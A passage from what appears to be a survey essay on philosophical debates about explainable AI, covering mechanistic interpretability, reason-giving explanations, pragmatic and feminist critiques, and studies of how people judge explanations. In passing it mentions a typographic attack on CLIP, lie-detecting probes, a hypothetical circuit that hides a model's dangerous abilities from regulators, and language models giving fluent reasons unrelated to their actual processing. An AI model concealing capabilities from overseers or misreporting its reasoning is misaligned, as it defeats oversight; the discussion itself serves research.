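The team located the last of these tasks in one family of neurons and traced its connections back to the input. The whole circuit contained about 50,000 parameters. To check whether the neurons detected curves in general or only particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial shapes. The neurons' responses did not depend on a shape's colour or on whether it was filled in, which counts against their detecting only particular objects.

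For the recomposition, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the steps the team had inferred. The new network responded to test images much as InceptionV1 did.

Kästner and Crook regard the reconstruction as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It is strong evidence that the inferred steps are enough to detect curves. Similar behaviour alone is not proof that InceptionV1 uses those steps, just as it could not be used to distinguish the two loan networks. But the researchers had also traced the steps in InceptionV1's own connections, and the two kinds of evidence together are convincing.

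### The argument from safety

Kästner and Crook call the usual approach to explainable AI "divide-and-conquer", because researchers develop many methods and match each one to a type of user, system and situation. This works for narrow purposes. LIME, for example, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. Kästner and Crook object that these separate explanations do not provide an understanding of how the trained system works as a whole. Using more methods does not solve this if nobody combines the results.

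They argue that safety requires this wider understanding. Developers cannot test a system on every input it will receive, so they have to anticipate how it will respond to new ones. They therefore need to know how its parts work together to produce its behaviour, which they can learn from mechanistic research. The EU's AI Act gives this argument some legal support, since it requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to properly understand its capacities and limitations.

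Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, as an example. When researchers stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but not explain why the label influenced CLIP more than the fruit did. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that responded both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

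The example supports a more limited conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. Anyone who thinks of putting a label on an apple can expose the weakness without examining the model's internals. Knowing about the neurons suggests this test and others like it, which is a real benefit for safety, but that benefit came from understanding only one feature of CLIP. The curve study also covers only part of the early processing in one network. Kästner and Crook call it a proof of principle and admit that mechanistic research may take much more time and labour than the usual methods. Since they wrote, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks, which makes it less likely that researchers can extend such results to a whole model.

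### Rabiza's version

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) uses the same account of explanation and first asks whether a neural network is a mechanism. A strict mechanist wants every relevant part described, including the physical ones. But a network is a mathematical object that usually runs as matrix operations on ordinary chips, and its "neurons" need not correspond to physical components. Rabiza replies that an explanation can leave out the hardware and still be a useful sketch of a mechanism, because the hardware rarely determines whether a decision is right. Hardware can matter when speed is important, for instance if a self-driving car's processor is too slow for its image recognition.

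Besides the curve detector, he discusses a study in which Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers also had one language model describe each feature or neuron and another use the description to predict when it would be active. These predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. Activating particular features also changed the model's output in predictable ways.

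These results show that researchers can find better units of explanation than single neurons, and that these units affect the model's behavior. They do not show that a list of features explains a whole decision. Nor do they show that the features are useful for other work, and Google DeepMind's later tests of that were disappointing.

Rabiza also argues that mechanisms can serve different audiences because they have levels. Developers can work with the details, while ordinary users get a simpler, higher-level description. Similarly, the Anthropic researchers could choose to extract a few broad features or many fine ones. A higher-level description would help a loan applicant who wanted a simpler account of the network, such as "it penalises both problems, and more when they occur together". But if she wants to know whether the lender should penalise poverty, she is asking a different question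 from the engineer, and simplifying the engineer's answer will not help her.

Rabiza concedes that revealing a model's workings does not necessarily make its outputs comprehensible, because networks may use subtle features that match no human concept. Readers also need some technical skill, and he wants more studies of how different audiences understand mechanistic explanations.

### From real causes to what society needs

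The argument for mechanism starts from the strong claim that mechanistic research can find real causes inside a model. Kästner and Crook conclude that such research can help meet society's demands on AI, including safety and trust. The loan network is a good test of this inference because its mechanism is fully known. Anyone who has read the description of its three units can predict every score it gives, but still has no justification for the lender's rule and does not know who should answer for the refusal. Even a complete mechanistic explanation is therefore not enough for fairness or accountability.

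The step is more plausible for safety, but it also requires someone with access to the model to look for the danger, recognise it and have the power to act. An airport could learn that its scanner relies on written labels to identify items and keep using it because a replacement is expensive.

The argument from trust has a similar gap. Kästner and Crook point out that people often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. Mechanistic research could make that belief true. But if the only person who understands the lender's model works for the lender, the applicant has little reason to be reassured.

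### What mechanistic researchers still have to decide

Even the search for causes involves questions that experiments alone cannot answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) support mechanistic research but think that unclear concepts are holding it back.

Williams and colleagues first question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. A sparse autoencoder produces more or fewer features depending on its settings, and researchers often treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the true level. The best way to divide a network may depend on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. If so, there may be no single account of how a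 whole model works, only several for different purposes.

Another problem is that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activity, and for what that thing represents, such as a curve. In the loan network, a researcher might find a unit that responds to every low-income applicant in the data. If nearly all of them live in the same district, the unit might represent income or the district. The researcher could identify the right unit but be wrong about what it represents, and so wrongly predict how the network would treat a wealthy applicant from that district.

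The problem is harder with terms such as "belief". Some researchers trained probes that could classify statements as true or false from a language model's internal activity, and one paper's title claimed that the model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that information in a model counts as a belief only if it guides the model's behaviour. Their objection led other researchers to a better experiment, in which they changed the internal activity to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

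Developers can understand a mechanism and still have to decide whether to keep it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that cause a model to withhold information. The first makes it hide dangerous abilities from regulators, the second makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it refuse to diagnose chest pain and send the user to emergency care. A search for concealment might flag all three. Developers should remove the first and keep the others, but they need ethical arguments to explain why.

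### Four requests for explanation

Yao's *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) also starts from Craver's work but does not give mechanism priority. For Craver, a cause is relevant if it makes a difference to the particular thing someone wants explained. People want different things explained, so they need different explanations, none of which can replace the others.

Yao sorts explanations along two axes. One runs from the mechanistic, which concerns the model, to the social, which concerns the people who receive its outputs and the role it plays among them. The other runs from a particular output to general patterns. Each combination has its own name, and the loan case supplies a request for each:

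| | Mechanistic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular** | Diagnostic: "What inside the model brought her score down to 0.10?" | Explication: "Can you explain my refusal in a way I can follow?" |
| **General** | Expectation: "How will the model treat other people with low incomes?" | Role: "Should a model like this decide who gets a loan?" |

Yao argues that each type needs its own test of success, because each helps people change something different. A diagnostic explanation helps an engineer change the model's output, so it has to identify the right causes. An explication has to make sense to the person who receives it. The types also depend on one another. A clear explication still fails if it misrepresents the model. Similarly, someone who knows only that a doctor was entitled to write a prescription cannot tell whether a faulty test led to the wrong drug.

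Yao classes LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic, and recommends calling such methods "AI Model Diagnostics" so that nobody mistakes them for full explanations. Yao compares them to a plane's flight recorder, which shows the state of the aircraft before a crash. Investigators also look at the pilots, maintenance crews and regulations, and must recommend how to prevent the next accident.

This is a better guide to what people need than the argument for mechanism alone, but the categories are uneven. LIME, for example, is mechanistic only in the critics' broad sense. The examples of role explanations include regulations and human reviewers, which control a model more than they explain it. Yao largely leaves social scientists to work out what a good role explanation would contain.

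### Whether a model can have reasons

When people ask someone to explain a decision, they usually expect to hear the person's reasons. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration the person acted on, which may be mistaken. Someone who eats spinach because he wrongly thinks it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason but no corresponding normative reason.

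Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems should give their motivating reasons. In their example, a manager, Herbert, ranks a job applicant, April, among the best three, but his software does not. The software may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so any choice he makes is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he is also not directly responsible for his choice, because he cannot know whether it wrongs April or harms his company.

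If Herbert knew the software's reasons, he could find out whether he and the software differ on the facts or on how the facts bear on the recommendation. In a variation of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, as a sign of bad character, or both. A counterfactual would tell Herbert only that April would have been recommended without the bribe, and he would have to work out why the bribe mattered.

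Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as a system's reason if it plays the right part in producing the recommendation, without claiming that the software is aware of its reasons. When a network is too complex to follow, they suggest building a simpler system that makes similar recommendations in similar cases, as LIME does, and attributing reasons to the simpler system. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own requirement to explain a recommendation by the information that actually contributed to it, because the simpler system might reach the same recommendations from different information.

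In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) is less worried about faithfulness. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this makes it easier to predict. A chess player can anticipate a computer's moves by assuming it knows the rules and wants to win, without studying its code. Zerilli applies this to neural networks, treating a network's inputs and learned generalisations as its beliefs, and doing its task as its desire.

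Zerilli then argues that machines doing a person's job should normally meet the same standard as the person. People who ask why a council banned tall buildings want the two or three considerations that decided the vote, not brain scans of its members. Such an explanation is often enough to assess a decision, provided it is brief and predicts what the decision-maker will do. In a well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Zerilli restates this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, which anyone who knows about wolves can reject. He accepts that engineers need deeper explanations to repair or control a system, so his argument leaves room for mechanistic research on safety.

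*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque. One difference is that people can be bound by the reasons they give. A loan officer who tells a rejected applicant that a missed payment was decisive will find it awkward to approve the next applicant with the same record. A chart from an explanation method does not constrain the model's later decisions in this way.

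Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the positions of both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues. He considers two families of theories about what a reason explanation is:

- On causal or dispositional theories, the explanation refers to states that make someone act, and these must include treating something as counting in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to that attitude.
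- On interpretative theories, the explanation shows what was good about the decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought it right, and must be able to assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods that explain them do not meet these conditions.

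He concludes that explainable AI gives other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and that calling them reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the system too heavily.

Part of this dispute is about the word "reason". Baum and colleagues define it by the role information plays, so Graff's first objection has force only if their definition leaves out something essential. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a talk by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the practice by arguing that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. That may show that the systems respond to useful information, but it is less clear that they treat it as favouring anything.

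Graff's warning matters more in practice. "Snow in the picture raised the score for wolf" exposes the error just as well as "the model believes that snow indicates a wolf", without suggesting that the model has a view about wolves. Herbert's needs can also be put in causal terms. He needs to know whether the bribe lowered April's score by itself, cancelled the effect of her degree, or did both. A method that reported these effects separately would help him whether or not anyone called them reasons.

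Baum and Zerilli claim that explainable AI can show what a system acted on, so that people can judge whether it was a good reason. Even if they are right, such an explanation would not by itself justify the decision, and Zerilli acknowledges that it only purports to do so. A refused loan applicant could learn that the model "believes" people like her default on their loans, but she would still need evidence that they do and an argument that the lender may hold it against her.

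Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, therefore want people affected by AI to receive justifications that connect a system's behaviour to its goals and principles. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what people hope to get from a right to explanation. In the loan case, the applicant would do better to question the lender, which chose the model and cut-off and can be asked to defend them.

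Mechanistic evidence can then help to check the lender's answer. If the lender claims to count low income only when an applicant has also missed a payment, the first unit shows that this is false, because it takes 0.20 off the score of everyone with a low income. The table of four scores also shows this, but nobody could write out such a table for a model with hundreds of inputs, so an auditor might have to look inside the model.

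## Philosophical arguments that explanation depends on people and setting

The lender's engineer and the refused applicant can both ask why the model returned 0.10, but an answer that satisfies one may be useless to the other. Mechanists can treat this as a matter of choosing the right level of detail for each person. Other philosophers think that even the standard for a good explanation depends on who asked for it and why.

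### Explaining as answering a question

Philosophers call a theory of explanation pragmatic if it refers to the audience. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), a non-pragmatic theory treats an explanation as the correct answer to a question, while a pragmatic theory treats it as a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. A list of the loan network's weights might be a correct answer to the applicant's question without being a good one. Since audiences know different things, pragmatists also accept that one event can have several explanations.

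*Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) describes a pragmatic theory by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that to explain something is to try to make another person understand it by answering their question. Causal realists hold instead that an explanation describes the mechanism behind an event, regardless of who is listening. A pragmatic theory suits the purpose of explainable AI, but it may allow false explanations if an explanation only has to satisfy the listener.

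In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that the field should aim for understanding, which does not require an explanation to be entirely true. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, a simple stand-in for a complex model can help people understand the model without matching it everywhere. The stand-in must fit the original well enough, come with a statement of where it fails, and make sense to its intended users.

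Students of a science are supposed to work their way up to the expert's explanation, but nobody expects those users, such as doctors or parole officers, to become computer scientists. Their background, interests and available time therefore help determine which stand-in is best. Páez found little evidence about this when he wrote. One experiment found that people solved credit-scoring problems better with decision tables than with decision trees or rules, but its participants were 51 business students. None of the methods in Guidotti and colleagues' survey came with a real experiment on how long people needed to understand the result.

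Páez is less of a pragmatist than his paper's title suggests. He thinks theories like Achinstein's lack objectivity, and he rejects explanations that only link inputs to outputs because they don't show what happens inside the model. He judges whether someone understands something by whether they can answer what-if questions about it. A person who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth, but can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped, knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why. By this standard, the loan applicant needs some grasp of how the model works, and the mechanists would agree.

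His case for stand-ins relies on the claim that nobody can trace a deep network's failures to particular causal paths inside it. Researchers have since traced some failures this way, finding, for example, that induction heads made models worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs". They still cannot do this for most decisions of large models, so his argument still supports using imperfect explanations in practice, but it does not justify giving up on true ones in principle.

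#### What people ask when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) gives the pragmatic view empirical support. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and argued that most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions instead of this research.

He found that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. The loan applicant's question has different answers depending on the foil she has in mind:

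| Her question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse me and approve my neighbour, who also has a low income? | The missed payment |
| Why did I score 0.10 when my brother, who also missed a payment, scored 0.40? | The low income |
| Why did I score 0.10 and not 0.70? | Both, with an extra penalty for the combination |

Explanations are also selective. People rarely want every cause of an event, and choose one or two from many. Statistics alone seldom satisfy them. If the lender told the applicant that people like her default more often, she would probably want to know why they do.

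Finally, explanations are social. The explainer has to guess what the listener already believes, and the listener can ask follow-up questions. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of spiders, beetles and other arthropods. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider and not a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the program counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it did not answer "octopus", which also has eight. The first answer depends on the picture, the second on the training data, and the third on the program's purpose, which is to classify only arthropods. An attribution for the picture could help explain how the program counted the legs, but not why it did not answer "octopus".

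Miller treats explanations as information about causes. The applicant's choice of foil determines which causes are relevant, but not whether an explanation is true. If she asks why the lender approved her neighbour and refused her, income cannot be the reason, because both have low incomes. Miller's review is therefore a strong argument for finding out what people are asking before explaining anything, and it is compatible with the realist view that the model determines the answer.

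### Feminist arguments about who decides

Pragmatists ask what the listener needs from an explanation, and feminist philosophers of science also ask who chose the standards for a good one. Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge is situated, meaning that people acquire it from a particular position in society and history. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick".

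*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) applies this idea to attribution. Researchers who propose an attribution method often list properties they call desirable, without saying for whom or for what purpose. The main argument for SHAP is that it is the only additive attribution with all the properties on its list. But in game theory, where Shapley values originated, mathematicians described some of these properties as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". For example, the requirement that the shares add up to the output makes attributions easy to read by hiding how features interact, as it did in the loan case.

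Leif Hancox-Li worked at Capital One, a bank, and the paper's best example is about loans. It concerns what SHAP should do when features are correlated. Suppose a simpler model gives a score of 0.70 to applicants with an adequate income and 0.30 to those with a low one, and ignores where they live. Half the applicants have low incomes, and all of them live in one district, where nobody else lives. The average score is 0.50, so for a low-income applicant SHAP has 0.20 to divide. It can do this in two ways:

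| Calculation | Low income | District |
|---|---|---|
| Vary each feature separately, ignoring the correlation | −0.20 | 0 |
| Respect the correlation | −0.10 | −0.10 |

SHAP's creators call ignoring the correlation between features "true to the model" and respecting it "true to the data". They recommend being true to the model for most uses. To support this, they tested how much loan applicants could reduce their risk by changing a single feature to its average value. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others. The test assumes that the model matters more than the situation in which a lender uses it.

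The objection is fair, but both rows of the table are correct. Ignoring the correlation shows an engineer that the software does not use addresses, while taking it into account shows a regulator that people in the district receive lower scores. Which method to use depends on the question, consistent with the feminist argument, but anyone who uses the same method will get the same numbers.

Hancox-Li and Kumar also argue that the standards could have been different. Statisticians had mostly measured a variable's importance to decide what to leave out of a model of some real process. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed calling a variable important if deleting it made predictions much worse. Others disagreed with him in print, but his view prevailed, partly because of his standing in the field. The statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch give more practical reasons for the success of the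 methods that followed, which took little computation, worked on any model and were easy to explain to users. LIME and SHAP later had similar advantages. The emphasis on prediction was therefore not inevitable, though this does not make it a mistake.

#### What would change in practice

Hancox-Li and Kumar want people affected by AI, especially those with little power, to help design explanations. They also want researchers to test explanations on specific audiences with real problems and to be wary of universal benchmarks. They recommend "seamful" charts, which are designed to expose their weaknesses. For instance, a chart could show the shares of strongly correlated features as uncertain so that data scientists trust it less readily.

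*Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) summarises two related proposals. Nicenboim and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct explanation and prefer to speak of a shared understanding between people and AI systems. In their design work, they use conversational agents and prototypes to let people's partial or mistaken understandings develop over time. Klumbyte and colleagues want explanation to openly address power and accountability, and to give marginalised people a central place through participatory and interactive methods.

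The lender could try all three approaches. Following Hancox-Li and Kumar, it would ask refused applicants what a refusal letter should contain before choosing an attribution method. Under Nicenboim and colleagues' approach, it would replace the letter with an exchange in which the applicant could say that the missed payment was a phone bill she had successfully disputed. Under Klumbyte and colleagues' approach, it would start by asking who set the cut-off and who can overrule it.

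Much of this advice, such as testing explanations on their real audience, follows from the pragmatic argument alone. The distinctively feminist claim is that people with less power often see things that others miss. This is plausible where the applicant has relevant experience, as with the phone bill, but that experience gives her no advantage in working out what the network's third unit does. Hancox-Li and Kumar do not test whether explanations improve when affected people help to design them, and they warn that participation will not solve every problem. Their position is not relativist, because they accept that some views are "less false" than others.

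### Lens, mirror and waves

Morreale and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, want to change the idea of explanation itself. They argue that mainstream research on explainable AI makes three assumptions, usually without stating them:

- What needs explaining exists inside the model.
- People can discover at least some of it.
- The tools and the people doing the explaining have hardly any effect on what they find.

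To examine these assumptions, they use three optical metaphors from the work of Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher. In refraction, a tool works like a lens and clearly shows something that was already there. In reflection, it works like a mirror, and the image may be distorted or incomplete, but the thing still exists independently of the observer. In diffraction, waves pass through narrow gaps, then spread and overlap to produce a pattern that depends on the whole arrangement.

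Barad took this last idea from quantum physics. Light passing through two narrow slits produces bright and dark bands on a screen, even when its particles arrive one at a time. If the experimenter measures which slit each particle goes through, the bands disappear. Niels Bohr concluded that what physicists observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad extended this to knowledge in general in a theory called agential realism. According to the theory, the act of observing draws the boundary between the observer, the instrument and the observed thing, which are not separate items with fixed properties beforehand. Observing also makes some things visible while excluding others.

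Morreale and colleagues apply the three metaphors to existing methods. They treat layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a lens. LRP starts from a network's output, such as its score for "dog", and passes shares of it backwards through the layers until every pixel has one. Users take the resulting heatmap as an exact record of the model's reasoning. SHAP is closer to a mirror, because the shares it assigns simplify what the model did.

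They are most critical of research on circuits, in which researchers replace a network's neurons with more readable features and then group these by what they seem to represent. Each step approximates the one before. In one published circuit, the researchers labelled a group of features "Michael Jordan", but some of them responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners.

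Other existing methods fit the diffraction metaphor better. A person who asks why a model chose one answer over another shapes the explanation by choosing the comparison. When people change an input and watch the output, what they learn depends on which changes they think to try. Morreale and colleagues therefore describe explanations as emerging from a model, a tool, a person and a setting together. They want researchers to compare several explanations and study where they agree and differ. They also think this makes researchers more responsible for what they leave out, since people who believe they are only revealing what is there have less reason to question who decided what to examine.

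#### An interface for explaining generated music

Morreale and colleagues illustrate the theory with an imaginary interface for a system that turns written descriptions into music. Users can change the prompt, the training data, the version of the model and the explanation method, then compare the results and other users' comments.

In one scenario, a developer wants to know what the model has learned about the word "sacred". She asks it for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then replaces "sacred" with "religious" or removes one region's music from the training data. Several people describe how the sacred quality changes. She may find that organs and choirs appear only when the training data include music from a particular region, which would suggest that the model has learned a narrow concept of sacred music. In another scenario, a musician trains simple classifiers to detect melody,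 accompaniment and background texture inside the model. The interface searches for passages where the classifiers disagree, and the musician may revise the categories as a result.

The third user is a copyright lawyer who wants to know which training song most influenced a generated one. The lawyer tries several attribution methods and subsets of the data until they find a candidate.

The musician can leave several explanations open, because musicians can reasonably disagree about whether a line is melody or accompaniment. This is a problem for the lawyer, because a court will want to know whether the song influenced the output, and two incompatible answers will not help it decide. The developer's discovery about organs and choirs is the kind of causal claim a mechanist would make, since she tests it by removing the music and observing what changes. The interface might be useful for all these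 purposes, but nobody has built or tested it, and Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual.

### What makes an explanation wrong

If explanations emerge when people use a model, it is unclear how an explanation could be wrong. Morreale and colleagues suggest that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly lead to it. But methods can also agree because they share a limitation. Methods that only compare inputs with outputs cannot tell the two loan networks apart, so they could all agree on how the score arises and still be wrong about one of the networks.

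A better test for a realist is to intervene on the model, as mechanistic researchers do. To check the claim that the loan network's third unit responds to low income, an engineer can switch the unit off and run the model on the neighbour, who has a low income and a clean record. His score stays at 0.50, so the claim is false. It would still be false if the applicant found it helpful, if it came from a participatory workshop, or if every other method appeared to support it.

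Morreale and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence themselves. The "Michael Jordan" label is embarrassing only because there is a fact about what makes those features respond, and the label does not match it. The comparison with quantum physics is also weaker than it looks. Measuring which slit a particle goes through changes what happens on the screen, but reading a neural network's activity does not change the network, and a researcher can run the same input again and get the same values. Even in the physics experiment, any competent laboratory using the same arrangement will find the same pattern.

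A more modest version of their argument holds. People have to choose which question to ask, which baseline to use and which parts to group together, because the model does not determine these. They should be able to defend their choices, which can change an explanation a great deal. In the loan case, a different baseline nearly halved the share that SHAP gave to low income. Once people have made these choices, evidence from the model can still show that their explanation is wrong.

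### Faithful or intelligible

Error becomes an urgent problem when people prefer an explanation that may not be true. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, researchers at the University of Siegen interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and distrusted long or pushy ones. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its decision in the same terms. Given a second prompt, ChatGPT turned the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers.

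The researchers then showed 166 people six reviews, each with one of these written explanations and a version in which LRP had highlighted words. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (writing much better), participants' ratings averaged 1.31 for ease of understanding and 1.22 for trust. They often found the highlighting arbitrary.

The highlighting meant little to readers, although it came from a method designed to reflect the classifier's calculations. The written explanations made sense to them, but the instructions for producing those explanations were not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and nobody checked whether the explanations did. Language models can produce fluent reasons that have nothing to do with how they reached an answer. The researchers describe this as a dilemma between faithfulness and intelligibility.

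The experiment illustrates the dilemma but does not measure it. The two kinds of explanation came from different classifiers, so participants were not comparing two accounts of the same decision. Higher trust was never misplaced, because ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly. Ratings for satisfaction and ease of understanding were almost perfectly correlated, so participants may have been giving one overall judgment.

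However, some interviewees admitted that their cues had misled them. One had believed that fake reviews were long and polished until seeing the correct answers. An explanation built from such cues could make a wrong decision sound right to people who share the mistake. Páez similarly thinks that explanations tailored to users' expectations are prone to oversimplification and bias.

#### Double accountability

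The Siegen researchers' solution is "double accountability". An explanation should have model-fit, meaning it makes the system's procedure understandable and open to checking. It should also have world-fit, meaning it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess. The researchers want future studies to test both.

One of the written explanations shows why the two need separate tests. A review of a toy bag called it a Christmas present for a daughter and then a birthday present for a son, and the explanation cited this contradiction as a sign of a fake. Shoppers can see the contradiction in the review, but they can't tell whether it influenced the classifier. The researchers could test this by editing the review so that both sentences mention the daughter's Christmas present, then running the classifier again. If the verdict and the classifier's confidence stayed the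 same, that would be evidence that the contradiction had not mattered. To test world-fit, they could check whether contradictions are more common in fake reviews.

Double accountability is a good standard, but the study does not apply it, since it asked only for people's impressions. The study also leaves open what to do when the two requirements conflict, as when the classifier relies on a pattern of punctuation that no shopper would find meaningful. The researchers could then state separately that the system relied on a statistical pattern people do not normally use, and that the contradiction is independent evidence about the review. The second statement would still help a shopper, and neither would mislead her about the system.

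On this view, any statement about why a system made its decision must at least be faithful, while its wording, emphasis and choice of question can depend on the audience's needs. European law similarly requires an intelligible account of the principles actually applied in credit decisions. Faithfulness is harder to achieve for large models, because researchers often cannot establish what the model relied on. In those cases an honest explanation has to include that uncertainty, even if people find it less satisfying.

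### Two critiques from outside the humanistic side

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, also examine the philosophical assumptions behind explanation methods, but reach a different conclusion from Morreale and colleagues. They sort methods by whether the original papers treat explanations as existing independently of people, and by how the papers justify claims to know them. Four ways of tracing an image classifier's output back to its input turn out to belong to four different schools of thought:

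| Method | Assumption about explanations | School |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | They exist, and people can calculate them directly | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | They exist, and a good one helps locate the object | Contemporary realist |
| LRP | They exist in people's minds, and a good one looks right | Interpretive |
| Integrated Gradients | They exist only relative to a reference image | Postmodern |

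If this is right, mainstream explainable AI is less uniform than Morreale and colleagues suggest. But the two papers differ on LRP, which Morreale and colleagues treat as a way to see something inside the model. Both readings have some basis, because LRP's inventors defined an explanation as a sum of shares of the output and then judged the results largely by how they looked. The labels can also seem arbitrary. Mattioli and colleagues class Integrated Gradients as postmodern because it needs a reference point, but class SHAP, which also needs one, as realist.

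They advise researchers to choose methods whose assumptions match their field, so medical researchers, for example, would use methods compatible with a realist view. What counts as a good explanation then depends partly on the setting, but the setting is an academic discipline, and patients have no say in the standard. "Interpretive" also doesn't mean humanistic here, because an engineer can design a heatmap to look right to people without asking any of them what they wanted to know.

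In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should move on from the field. The 49 authors come from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They focus on explanations that use a second, simpler model to explain a black box, an approach they consider paradoxical. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no separate explanation. They conclude that either the second model is unfaithful or nobody can know whether it is faithful.

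Such explanations can still be useful despite the paradox. Páez's example is a subway map, which can misstate distances but show stations correctly, and passengers can manage well if they know which parts are accurate. Researchers can also measure how often a simple model agrees with the original on new inputs. The paradox is a stronger objection to presenting a simplified model as a complete account.

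Afroogh and colleagues propose a programme with four parts. Experts would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without having to explain its internals. Philosophers and scientists would develop firmer foundations for knowledge gained from AI. Developers would adapt systems to particular communities of users. Specialists would continue to study the internals of models, without claiming that their findings explain the world outside the models.

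Adapting systems to communities is close to what humanistic researchers want, but Afroogh and colleagues' programme as a whole is not humanistic. They explicitly leave human-centred approaches out of their critique and judge the field by DARPA's goal of user trust. Their main alternative to explanation is verified performance. The lender could meet that standard by showing that applicants who score below 0.45 usually default, without explaining anything to them.

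## Experiments on the kinds of explanation people give and prefer

Researchers may favour mechanistic explanations because people want them. If most people want to know how an AI system works, the humanistic complaint is much weaker. Psychologists have studied such preferences for decades, mostly in studies that didn't involve AI, and their findings seem to conflict. In *Understanding 'How'*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) describe two lines of research. In one, adults and children prefer to hear what something is for, even when they could hear how it works. In the other, people seek out mechanisms and value them highly.

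### Three explanations of one stop

Suppose a self-driving car turns a corner and stops at a crossing where two people are waiting. Someone could explain the stop in three modes:

- A mechanistic explanation gives an earlier cause: "The car stopped because two people were waiting at the crossing."
- A teleological explanation gives a purpose: "The car stopped to let two people cross safely."
- A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome: "If nobody had been at the crossing, the car would have driven on."

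"Mechanistic" is broader here than in the debate about explainable AI. It covers any cause that came before the action, including causes outside the car, such as pedestrians. An account of the car's internal calculations would also be mechanistic, but psychologists have rarely tested explanations of that kind.

### The driving experiments

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports two online studies that tested the three modes with American participants. In the first, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car braked hard when a ball rolled out from behind a truck. In another, it cut between cars to reach a motorway exit. The researchers told participants where the blue car was going, and told half of them that it drove itself.

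For each animation, participants described what the car did and then answered three more questions. The teleological question was why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal. The mechanistic question was how the situation influenced the car. The counterfactual question was what changes to the scenario would make the car act differently. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 986 explanations, not counting the descriptions.

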